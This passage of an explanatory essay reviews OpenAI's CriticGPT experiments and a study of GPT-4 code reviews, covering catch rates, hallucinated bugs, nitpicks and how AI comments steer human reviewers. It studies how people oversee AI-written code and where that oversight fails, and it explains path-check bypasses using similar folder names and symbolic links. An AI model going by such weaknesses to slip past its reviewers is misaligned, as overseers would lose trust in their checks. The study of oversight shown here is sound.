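5. Consider all the critiques from every round and choose the one with the highest total of *reward score + bonus × number of comments*.

The critic writes 4 critiques in the first round. In each of the other three rounds, it writes 4 continuations for each of 2 critiques, which adds 8. The total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 critiques for each one that a reviewer sees.

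The size of the bonus determines how long the chosen critique will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has found three candidates whose reward scores fall as they get longer:

| Candidate | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Total with bonus 0.3 | Total with bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 comments | 2.8 | 2.8 | **3.7** | 4.3 |
| 5 comments | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | **4.5** |

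Without a bonus for each comment, the shortest critique ranks highest. Going from two comments to three lowers the reward score by 0.2 points, so the three-comment critique ranks higher than the two-comment one only if the bonus is above 0.2. Going from three to five lowers the score by 0.8 points, or 0.4 per added comment, so the bonus must be above 0.4 for the five-comment critique to rank higher. A larger bonus therefore leads to weaker comments in exchange for a higher catch rate.

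McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, and CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four or five comments depending on the bonus. Their CriticGPT results use the four-comment setting unless they say otherwise. The same search with ordinary ChatGPT gave four to seven comments and more complete critiques, but never reached high precision. Users can change the bonus without retraining the critic.

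Nobody knows which setting is best for training. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of ratings with each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive.

The search also keeps the critic from responding that a program is fine, because every critique in it starts with a forced quotation. This does no harm in a test where every program has a known bug, but if most programs were sound, the reviewer would have to dismiss a false alarm or a nitpick for each sound one.

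### The insecure file path check

One of CriticGPT's critiques concerns a function that should open files in a folder called `/safedir` and refuse to open any others. The task comes from an earlier security experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 47 people were given programming tasks and 33 of them had an AI assistant. Only four people in each group wrote a secure solution to this task, or 12% of those with the assistant and 29% of those without. The assistant's code often checked only whether the path started with `/safedir`.

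GPT-4's solution was somewhat better. In simplified form, it was:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError()
return open(path)
```

The first line simplifies the requested path. For example, it turns `/safedir/../secret.txt` into `/secret.txt`, because the two dots mean "go up one folder," and the check then rejects it. But two other tricks still get past the check.

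One way to get around the check is to request a file in a folder with a similar name. The path `/safedir_private/keys.txt` starts with `/safedir`, so it passes even though it is in a different folder. The other is to use a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. If `/safedir/shortcut` redirects to `/secret.txt`, the path passes the check but the function opens the secret file.

CriticGPT quoted the line with `startswith` and identified both problems. It recommended comparing the paths with `commonpath` or using a "more robust method of path containment." According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `commonpath` finds the folders that two paths share, while `abspath` tidies a path without following links. `realpath` does follow links. The table shows what each version of the check would do.

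| Requested file | Should it open? | GPT-4's check | With `commonpath` | With `realpath` and `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | Yes | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| `/safedir/../secret.txt` | No | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir_private/keys.txt` | No | **Opens** | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir/shortcut`, linked to `/secret.txt` | No | **Opens** | **Opens** | Refuses |

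The critique describes two real bugs, but the specific repair it names fixes only one. A programmer who made only that change would have a solution that Perry and colleagues would grade as only partly secure. An experiment that scores critiques by whether they mention a known bug would still count this one as a full success.

OpenAI's announcement shows only this comment, but the full critique has two more. One is about the function opening files only for reading, with a warning of "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions." The task didn't require writing to files, and read-only access is generally safer. The other is a warning that printing error messages could reveal sensitive information, which is possible but much less serious than letting someone open the wrong file. The critique ends with a statement that all of these issues must be fixed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that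 CriticGPT overstated the severity of the two additional issues. A reviewer would have to notice this and delete or soften those two comments.

In another of their samples, CriticGPT made two specific complaints about an encryption program, and the researchers say at least one is a hallucinated bug. It is probably the complaint about the name the program uses to load a library. The other is that the program discards the tag needed to detect tampering with the encrypted message, which Perry and colleagues also count as a security mistake.

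The file path bugs also occur in real software. In July 2025, two entries in public vulnerability databases, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), described them in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools and data. The server could allow access to files outside the permitted folders if a path used a symbolic link or merely began with the name of a permitted folder. Both entries rate the problem as highly severe, and newer versions of the server fix it.

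### Replacing the contractors with models

Inserting bugs by hand is slow, and the results differ from the mistakes that models make. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which they thought would probably produce errors closer to a model's own. Leike had already warned that if an AI system inserts the flaws, a similar system may recognize them because it can predict what it would have done given the same instruction.

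Later work on training models to repair code tried this and ran into a different problem. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both inserts bugs into software and fixes them. Given simple instructions, it mostly made superficial changes to single lines and learned little from them. It produced more useful bugs when the researchers encouraged it to remove large pieces of code and to draw on past changes to the software.

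*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a bug counts as valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test. Training on this criterion alone can make the bugs increasingly unrealistic, because a program can fail a test in many ways that no programmer or model would produce by accident. The researchers address this by tying the training to a set of reference bugs, which someone still has to collect.

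Other researchers have tried to train critics without human ratings. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) argues that such ratings are costly and of uncertain quality, and instead rewards a critique based on how good the answer is after a model uses the critique to revise it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also judges a code critic by the revised code. On a set of competition problems, the share solved rose from 11.8% after one round of critique and revision to 15.2% after three.

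These methods measure how much a critique helps a model, which may differ from how much it helps a person. A model given a vague or partly wrong comment may still fix the right line, and the comment then gets a high reward. A person using the same comment to decide whether to trust the program has to work out which parts of it are true.

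## What people, the critic and teams of both caught and invented in code

OpenAI tested whether its contractors could tell CriticGPT's true comments from its false ones, and found that they partly could. Contractors who had CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews written without it.

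### How contractors reviewed the programs

The reviewers came from the same pool as the contractors who had inserted the bugs, and had the same median of five years of Python experience. Each reviewer received a question and a program, and wrote a critique of the program. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. McAleese and colleagues report that the median review took around 50 minutes. That is a long time for a program of perhaps 40 lines, so haste is unlikely to explain most of what the reviewers missed.

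Some contractors began with an empty form. Others began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, and could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. In the experiment on summaries, by contrast, labelers had to click on a model's critique to adopt it. Here, a contractor who changed nothing submitted the critic's review. A human-critic team could therefore easily be as complete as the critic, but could make fewer false claims only if the person edited the critique.

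Contractors from the pool then compared critiques of the same program, four at a time, using the rating form from CriticGPT's training. They read a description of the known bug, weren't told who or what had written each critique, and never rated their own. They may sometimes have guessed which critiques were CriticGPT's, since all three of its samples in the paper's appendix end with nearly the same remark about issues that need to be addressed or fixed.

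In one of the paper's illustrations of what the raters had to decide, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT's code creates *n* separate lists, and a contractor replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which puts the same list in all *n* places, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. A critique that explains this catches the inserted bug. Another critique, that the name `n_lists` isn't very descriptive, is a nitpick.

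As printed, the illustration also contains a function, `reverse_list`, that returns a list without its last item instead of reversing it. This error looks unintended, since nothing in the illustration mentions it. A critique that reported only this error would be correct but would still count as missing the inserted bug. The raters therefore also judged completeness, meaning whether a critique covered every clear and severe problem, planted or not.

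### How the choice of bugs affects the comparison

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of programs. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers, which they found by looking for programs with a low rating and a clear explanation of what was wrong.

Testing on natural bugs favors people because a person had already caught each one, and contractors working alone did write complete critiques more often on these programs than on those with inserted bugs. But the natural bugs were less severe on average, so catching one matters less.

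The inserted bugs bias the comparison between models and human reviewers in both directions. CriticGPT has an advantage because it was trained on bugs of the same kind. But contractors checked that a critic sometimes missed each bug, which puts the models at a disadvantage because nobody screened the bugs in the same way against human reviewers. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, since much of the data came from contractors who were trying to get bugs past ChatGPT.

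Every program in both sets had a known bug, so the comparison can't measure over-rejection.

### Bugs caught and problems invented

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues show these catch rates as bars without numbers. A separate chart in their appendix compares five versions of the models. All five seem to have caught between 60% and 90% of the inserted bugs, because the chart's scale has marks at 70% and 80% but none at 60% or 90%.

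The researchers read some of the human reviews to find out why people did worse. They thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone. The next reasons were gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some bugs. So a good part of the critic's lead comes from listing more problems, which raises anyone's catch rate. Contractors might have caught more bugs if OpenAI had asked for at least four comments per program, though they would presumably have invented more too.

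McAleese and colleagues say one could surely find people who would outperform the models. They chose these contractors as representative of the people who rate ChatGPT's code in practice. That is the right comparison for OpenAI's purposes, but it provides little evidence of how CriticGPT would compare with a specialist reviewing code in their own field.

The paper's charts and text give this order:

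| | Person alone | Team | CriticGPT alone | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs caught | Fewest | Not shown | Most | Far more than people, fewer than CriticGPT |
| Complete critiques | Far fewer than teams | About as many as CriticGPT | About as many as teams | Fewer than CriticGPT |
| Critiques with a hallucinated bug or nitpick | Fewest | Between people and CriticGPT | More than teams | Most |

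The rankings for completeness and for false claims hold on both sets of bugs. According to the abstract, teams "catch similar numbers of bugs" to critics, but the chart of catch rates doesn't include teams, so this claim appears to rest on the completeness ratings.

CriticGPT hallucinated and nitpicked much less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it still did so quite often. It caught more problems than people did, but also invented more. Which is the better reviewer depends on how much false alarms matter. Teams of people and CriticGPT have a clearer advantage over CriticGPT alone, because their critiques were about as complete and made fewer false claims.

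Adding people gave OpenAI an improvement that it did not get by making the critic more cautious. McAleese and colleagues tested this by using their search procedure to vary how many comments CriticGPT makes. They plotted versions averaging two to five comments on the programs with natural bugs. Longer critiques were more complete but had more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, so the versions form a curve, or frontier, along which the critic gains on one measure only by losing on the other. The teams lay beyond this curve, with a combination of completeness and accuracy that none of the settings matched.

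This matters because deleting comments carelessly would also reduce false claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic makes four comments on each of 100 programs. In 60 programs one comment describes the serious bug, and in 40 programs one comment describes a hallucinated bug. A contractor who deletes one comment per program at random will remove about 10 hallucinated bugs, but also about 15 real ones. A contractor who checks the comments might remove 20 hallucinated bugs and lose only 3 real ones. One would expect this kind of checking to produce a result beyond the frontier.

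### Which reviews the raters preferred

The raters also gave each critique an overall rating, which allowed McAleese and colleagues to calculate how often one kind of critique beat another. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to those of people more than 80% of the time. The margins were smaller on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference for the first | 69% confidence interval |
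|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Team over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Most papers report 95% intervals, which would be nearly twice as wide. The interval for teams would run from about 56% to 65%, still clearly above the 50% that would mean no preference.

The 63% figure has caused some confusion because it describes two comparisons. The paper's abstract uses it for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI's announcement uses it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are right because the two results are almost identical.

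The announcement also says that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." It later explains that a second trainer preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. The figure reflects judgments of overall quality, not a 60% increase in bugs found or a 60% drop in mistakes. A tie counts as half a win, so 60% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses.

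For the charts, McAleese and colleagues converted preferences into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

Equal scores give a preference rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. A preference rate of 80% is therefore a lead of about 240 points, and CriticGPT's 62.8% over people on natural bugs is a lead of about 90. CriticGPT's advantage is much smaller on these bugs, which ChatGPT made and a person had already noticed. They favor people and are less like CriticGPT's training data, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

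In the preference ratings, teams beat unaided people by no more than CriticGPT did on its own, and the difference between 60.4% and 62.8% is small enough to be noise. This is odd, because the teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer false claims. Perhaps the raters gave little weight to the false claims that people had removed, or failed to recognize them as false in the critic's version. Contractors may also have made some comments worse by editing them. McAleese and colleagues warn that style influences preferences, which can make a model look better than it is, so the ratings for specific flaws are probably more useful evidence.

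### How people used the comments

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often kept its comments unchanged or removed them. They reworded comments less often and seldom added their own.

Another of the paper's samples is a pair of functions that a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues wrote to encrypt and decrypt a string. One of CriticGPT's two specific complaints is that the decrypting function returns its result without turning it back into text. This is true, since encrypting and decrypting the word `hello` gives `b'hello'`, a sequence of bytes that Python doesn't treat as equal to the original string. The other complaint is that the encrypting function doesn't handle messages that aren't strings, which is a nitpick at best because the task was about strings. A careful reviewer would keep the first comment and delete the second, and two minutes of running the code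 would be enough to decide.

The frequent deletions show that contractors didn't just pass on whatever the critic wrote. These deletions and the lower rate of false claims are fairly good evidence that people can filter out some of a critic's hallucinated bugs when they have time to test each comment and the programs are short.

But human reviewers still missed many of the critic's false claims, and teams reported more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than people working alone. Dong says that teams hallucinate less than the model alone, which is correct but leaves out that unaided people hallucinated least. OpenAI also acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing the model's hallucinations.

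The measured rate may even be too low, because the raters came from the same pool as the reviewers and had similar knowledge. A false comment about an obscure library that convinces a reviewer may well convince a rater too, and the comments reviewers keep are likely to be the convincing ones. The raters had a description of the known bug, but that doesn't help much in judging a false claim about some other line.

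The published results also don't show how many of the deleted comments were false. A team's completeness could stay the same because people deleted only bad comments, or because they deleted some good ones and made up for them with additions. Additions were rare, so careful deletion is the more likely explanation. Their rarity also suggests that people did little to find what the critic had missed. Teams' critiques were no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote alone, even though contractors had most of an hour and could run the program. They may have stopped searching once they had a list, or the remaining bugs may have been too hard for them. Having the same people review the programs before seeing the critique would be a good way to find out.

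Later work gives some reason for caution about relying on people as a filter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of oversight methods in which human judges have access to an AI system's output. It concludes that it isn't easy to meaningfully assist judges who know the system is usually but not always right. CriticGPT's contractors were in much the same position, though they had a program they could run. In a later experiment, professional developers who received an AI review found no greater number of serious bugs than those who didn't.

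### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

All the programs described so far had a bug that someone already knew about. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as "flawless." Most of these tasks had nothing to do with code, so this also tested whether a critic trained on code can find mistakes elsewhere. They used CriticGPT without the search procedure, a version that makes fewer claims.

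When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers marked "flawless."

The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding serious flaws. SiliconANGLE (2024) overlooked this difference when it reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the answers marked as flawless.

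The rate for all answers would be 24% multiplied by the share in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but McAleese and colleagues don't give that share. If it was half, reviewers would have lowered the rating of 12% of all answers. If it was a quarter, they would have lowered 6%, the same as for a second person without a critique. The answers in which CriticGPT reported no problem may also have had flaws, but nobody reviewed those with a critique.

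The difference could also come from the answers themselves. If CriticGPT works, the answers it flags are worse than average, and a second person reading them without a critique would probably have lowered more than 6% of the ratings. A better experiment would randomly assign the flagged answers to reviewers with and without the critique. It would also need a way to check who was right, because a persuasive but false critique can lead someone to lower a rating too. The 24% counts the reviewers' verdicts, and there was no known error to compare them with.

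The two rates are still a reasonable comparison for deciding which answers to check again. Suppose OpenAI has room for 100 more reviews of supposedly flawless answers. If it picks the answers at random and gives reviewers no help, it can expect to find about 6 that deserve a much lower rating. If it picks answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem and shows reviewers the critique, it can expect about 24, minus any that reviewers marked down only because the critique misled them. McAleese and colleagues say that critics found hundreds of errors this way. They found even more by starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, which also reduced the share of hallucinated problems.

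In the other 76% of cases, the review didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those critiques will have been false and others true but minor, and in some cases the reviewer may have wrongly dismissed a serious flaw. A rate this high may be acceptable for cleaning up training data, where a single bad example may be copied many times, but people who use a critic every day might soon stop reading its comments.

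### Choosing between a working program and a broken one

A more complete list of flaws is useful mainly if it leads to better decisions. McAleese and colleagues tested this on problems from programming competitions, where automatic tests determine whether a solution works. They gave contractors two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working solution and couldn't run the code.

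The critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder. Contractors with critiques did only slightly better, by an amount that could easily be chance. Similarly, critiques from Saunders and colleagues' model did not clearly help people choose between two written answers.

McAleese and colleagues suspected the test put the critic at a disadvantage. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they had to sample many solutions to find one that passed, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger critic with more attempts might have helped, and they thought this kind of test would become more useful as models improved.

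Reviewers also worked under harder conditions than in the main experiment, where they had no such time limit and could run the code to test a comment. Here they had to judge critiques of a difficult algorithm by reading alone. To check whether a solution fails when two numbers are equal, for example, a reviewer who can run the code can just try it, but one who can't has to trace the calculation by hand. Reviewers also had critiques of both solutions, so they had to weigh any false complaint about the working program against the real bug in the other. The negative result may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of checking critiques as to flaws in the critiques themselves.

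### What the experiments left untested

The programs were short and CriticGPT saw no other files. McAleese and colleagues say this setting does not represent the agents they expect in the future. OpenAI adds in its announcement that supervising such agents will require methods that help people understand long, complex tasks, and that some tasks may be too complex even for an expert with a model's help.

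They also didn't study bugs spread over many lines. Attaching a comment to a quoted passage works well when a single line is wrong. But suppose one part of a shop's software stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars. Each part is fine by itself, so a comment on either has to explain how the two fit together. Such a bug is harder to point to and harder for the reviewer to confirm.

Reviewers had only one critique and couldn't ask the critic to justify a claim. McAleese and colleagues think that longer exchanges, such as debates between models, may be substantially stronger. They didn't know at what point people would need help judging the critiques, which Wen and colleagues later studied using exam questions.

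The largest gap in the evidence is whether better reviews lead to better models. To test this, OpenAI would have to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare their code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive as well, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" gives one reason why more thorough reviews might not improve training. Different people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in a large set of ratings, but a critic's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern. If CriticGPT regularly flags missing error handling and raters regularly accept the criticism, training will reward programs with needless checks, even though each review looks more thorough. The experiments measured reviews one at a time, so they couldn't detect this. OpenAI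 nevertheless announced that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its trainers' rating process.

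## Why professional developers with an AI review found no more serious bugs

OpenAI's contractors wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with and without a review written by GPT-4. Those who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but they found no more of the serious bugs the researchers had planted.

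Models have improved a lot since then, so a newer one would have given the developers better reviews. How the developers used those reviews probably depends less on the model.

### Three ways to review the same programs

All but one of the participants were working as developers, and their median programming experience was ten years. They reviewed small Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs, between one and seven in each.

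Most of these 48 issues concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked correctly. Tufano and colleagues chose this mix to match ordinary code review, where earlier research had found that about three quarters of issues are of this kind. Going by their percentages, about 34 were maintainability issues, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicts the program. Only about 14 were functional defects, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

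The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one in each of these conditions:

- The developer had no review to start from.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, which had received a one-sentence request for a detailed code review.
- The developer started from a perfect review, which named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it and told the developers that a machine had generated it.

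The comments appeared in the code editor, attached to the relevant lines. As in OpenAI's experiment, reviewers could keep, reword or delete them and add their own. They could also run the program and some basic tests. Not everyone finished, so the analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 from each of the three conditions, with the same programs in each.

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
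| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues in the review provided | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean time in minutes (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

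GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, which was most of an unaided developer's total. Developers who started from these reviews still found no more serious bugs than those who worked without them.

Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, to find out whether the additional ones mattered. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and those that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's low-rated comments described a method's logic as sound but suggested adding explanatory comments.

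These ratings are somewhat shaky. The two raters seldom disagreed by the full two points, but their agreement was modest, at 0.315 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also read the descriptions of the planted issues from the perfect reviews, and the one for the hexadecimal error opens with "There is a critical bug," which could easily raise a rating. The significant difference was between the planted issues and all the others, so GPT-4's extra findings may have been no more trivial than the ones people added. The experiment also didn't measure how many of the reported issues were false.

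The finding of no improvement is uncertain too. In a regression that adjusts for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, the estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero. But the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved the odds or nearly doubled them. If unaided developers find an issue half the time, developers with the review could find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. The true range is probably wider, because the regression has no term for individual reviewers and so treats issues in the same review as independent. In the experiment on summaries, critiques slightly more than doubled the odds that people found a planted flaw. The code review experiment can barely rule out an effect that large, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too small.

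### How many comments developers kept

According to the paper, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 identified, but the averages (7.1 out of 8.8) give 81%.

The paper doesn't show how the researchers calculated the 89%, but they recorded a percentage for each review and may have averaged those, which would give a short review as much weight as a long one. For example, if one developer keeps both comments in a two-comment review and another keeps 7 of 14, the average of the percentages is 75%, although they kept only 9 of the 16 comments, or 56%. GPT-4's reviews did vary this much in length, from no issues to 14. If developers deleted a larger share of the comments in long reviews, both figures could be right.

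By either figure, developers accepted most of what GPT-4 wrote. Tufano and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers considered most of the issues valid, but nobody independently checked whether they were. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, often deleted CriticGPT's comments.

### How a list of findings steers attention

A developer who receives a list of findings has to read the code at each place listed and decide whether the comment is right. After spending time and effort on those places, they may feel that they have reviewed the program. Tufano and colleagues think this is why developers with GPT-4's review found hardly any planted issues that weren't already in it.

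The lines developers commented on support this explanation. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 distinct lines, while the 24 unaided reviews covered 484. Developers who started with a list looked in the same places as one another more often than unaided developers did. In the Java number converter, for example, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three such issues.

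Developers with GPT-4's review also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review (11.8 minus 7.1), compared with 7.7 for those working alone. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4's review already listed some of the issues they would have found.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what the steering may have cost. If an unaided developer finds a share *h* of the issues, GPT-4 names a share *c*, and each misses issues independently of the other, then a developer who keeps GPT-4's correct comments and searches as well as usual should find

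*c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

With *c* at 42% and *h* at 50%, this comes to 71%. Developers should have added 29 percentage points to GPT-4's 42, but they added about 8. The comparison is rough because the 42% is a mean and the 50% a median, and developers may have deleted some correct comments. Steering may not explain all of the shortfall. The issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find, in which case people would have missed many of them anyway.

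The drawback may be larger when several people review the same change. Two reviewers who each independently find half of the issues will together find 75% of them. If both start from the same list and look in the same places, the second may find almost nothing new.

Things other than AI comments also steer reviewers, and steering can help. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another, with 85 people, existing review comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that deliberately steers people towards regions of a file that raise the kinds of concern human reviewers tend to act on.

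The problems missing from the list therefore matter a great deal. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the files that give coding agents their standing instructions. About 25% of human comments concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5% of AI comments. Only 3% of human comments concerned formatting, compared with 19% of AI comments. When three AI reviewers received the same changes and the full repository, each reproduced less than 4% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These rates may not apply to code, because the files are mostly prose and a concern that an AI reviewer doesn't raise isn't necessarily a missed bug. But a reviewer steered by the list can easily overlook omissions, since a missing check has no line for a comment to point to.

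### Showing the AI review second

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before seeing the AI's. The AI's list then wouldn't influence where they look, and it could still add issues they had missed. If the developer and the AI miss issues independently, the result would be the 71% calculated above. The researchers say this order won't save time, and they didn't test it.

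Developers may also dislike reviewing code before they see the AI's findings, so a team that adopts this recommended order may have to enforce it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the company WirelessCar Sweden with two versions of a review tool. One showed an AI review at the start, while the other answered questions when the developer asked. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, neither version withheld the AI's findings until the developer had finished, and preferring a tool doesn't mean finding more bugs with it.

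### What the perfect review shows about trust and time

Developers who received the perfect review kept essentially all of its comments. Every comment was true, so a careful reviewer would have kept them too, and keeping them isn't evidence of blind trust. The developers also raised 5.6 further issues per review, so they evidently didn't assume the list was complete. Testing their trust would have required a condition with some convincing but false comments.

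The perfect review didn't save any time. Developers who had it spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. Developers may not know that a review is perfect, so they still have to understand each comment, compare it with the code and decide whether to search further. Tufano and colleagues found no significant difference in time, and they discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as errors. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that AI reviews slow people down, and it provides no evidence that they speed people up.

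Developers given the perfect review reported about twice the share of planted issues that unaided developers did, but rated their confidence only 0.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding how a program works, which a list of its faults doesn't explain.

Other evidence on time is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review duration by 23%. But in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviews had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

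A longer review is also not necessarily a closer one. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labeled as written by an AI tool, and the labeled passages differed between participants.

Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. However, their eyes moved in steps of about the same length as on unlabeled code, and shorter steps would have suggested more detailed reading. Participants therefore seem to have spent more time on the labeled code without reading it more closely, even though many said they had been more thorough. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many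 faults participants found, and they didn't study AI reviews. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that developers who spend longer reviewing code are reviewing it more carefully.

### Why OpenAI's experiment came out differently

The two experiments differed in nearly every part of their design:

| | OpenAI's contractors | Professional developers |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | CriticGPT, trained to write critiques | GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt |
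| Critic compared with unaided people | Caught far more inserted bugs | Named slightly fewer planted issues |
| Code | One block of perhaps 40 lines | Whole programs of 75 to 528 lines |
| Flaws | Subtle bugs | Mostly maintenance problems |
| Reviewers | Median of five years with Python | Median of ten years of programming |
| Pay | Paid | None mentioned |
| Median time per review | About 50 minutes | 37 to 50 minutes, depending on the condition |
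| Main measure of help | Ratings of completeness, false claims and quality | Share of planted issues found |

The critic's quality probably matters most. CriticGPT was much better at finding bugs than the contractors, while GPT-4 was slightly worse than the developers at finding the planted issues. If people mostly adopt a critic's findings and add little, a strong critic will help them a lot and a mediocre one won't help at all. Suppose a critic finds 80% of the flaws and a developer working alone would find 50%. If the developer, when using the critic, finds only a quarter of what they normally would among the remaining flaws, together they find about 83%. That is far more than the developer would find alone, but less than 3 points more than the critic finds alone.

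Both experiments fit this description. In OpenAI's, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote far more complete critiques than unaided contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The professional developers did about as well as GPT-4's review when they were given it, and found nearly all the bugs when given a review that listed them all.

The experiments also look more opposed than they are because they measured different outcomes. If Tufano and colleagues had counted only the issues in each review, they would have reported a rise of more than 50%. The completeness ratings that McAleese and colleagues used at OpenAI are a better measure than a raw count, but they don't report what share of bugs the human-AI teams caught, which could be compared with the developers' 50%. Their only test of decisions against known answers, which used contest problems, also showed no significant benefit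 from critiques.

Program length may explain part of the difference. Four comments can cover much of a 40-line program, so a reviewer who focuses on them misses little. In a 500-line program, most of the code lies outside the places the comments address. Contractors also had over a minute for each line, while the developers spent roughly ten seconds. The extra time may explain why contractors deleted more of the critic's comments, but not why their reviews were more complete with help than without.

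Experience could matter because better reviewers have less to gain from the same critic. Tufano and colleagues also mention that some of the developers may have been new to AI reviews and unsure how far to trust them. This is less likely today. In a late 2025 survey of 447 Microsoft engineers, 81% used AI for code review at least occasionally (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*).

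Pay is the least convincing explanation. Volunteers may stop searching sooner than paid contractors, but that would affect developers with and without an AI review alike, unless the review's ready-made list makes stopping especially tempting.

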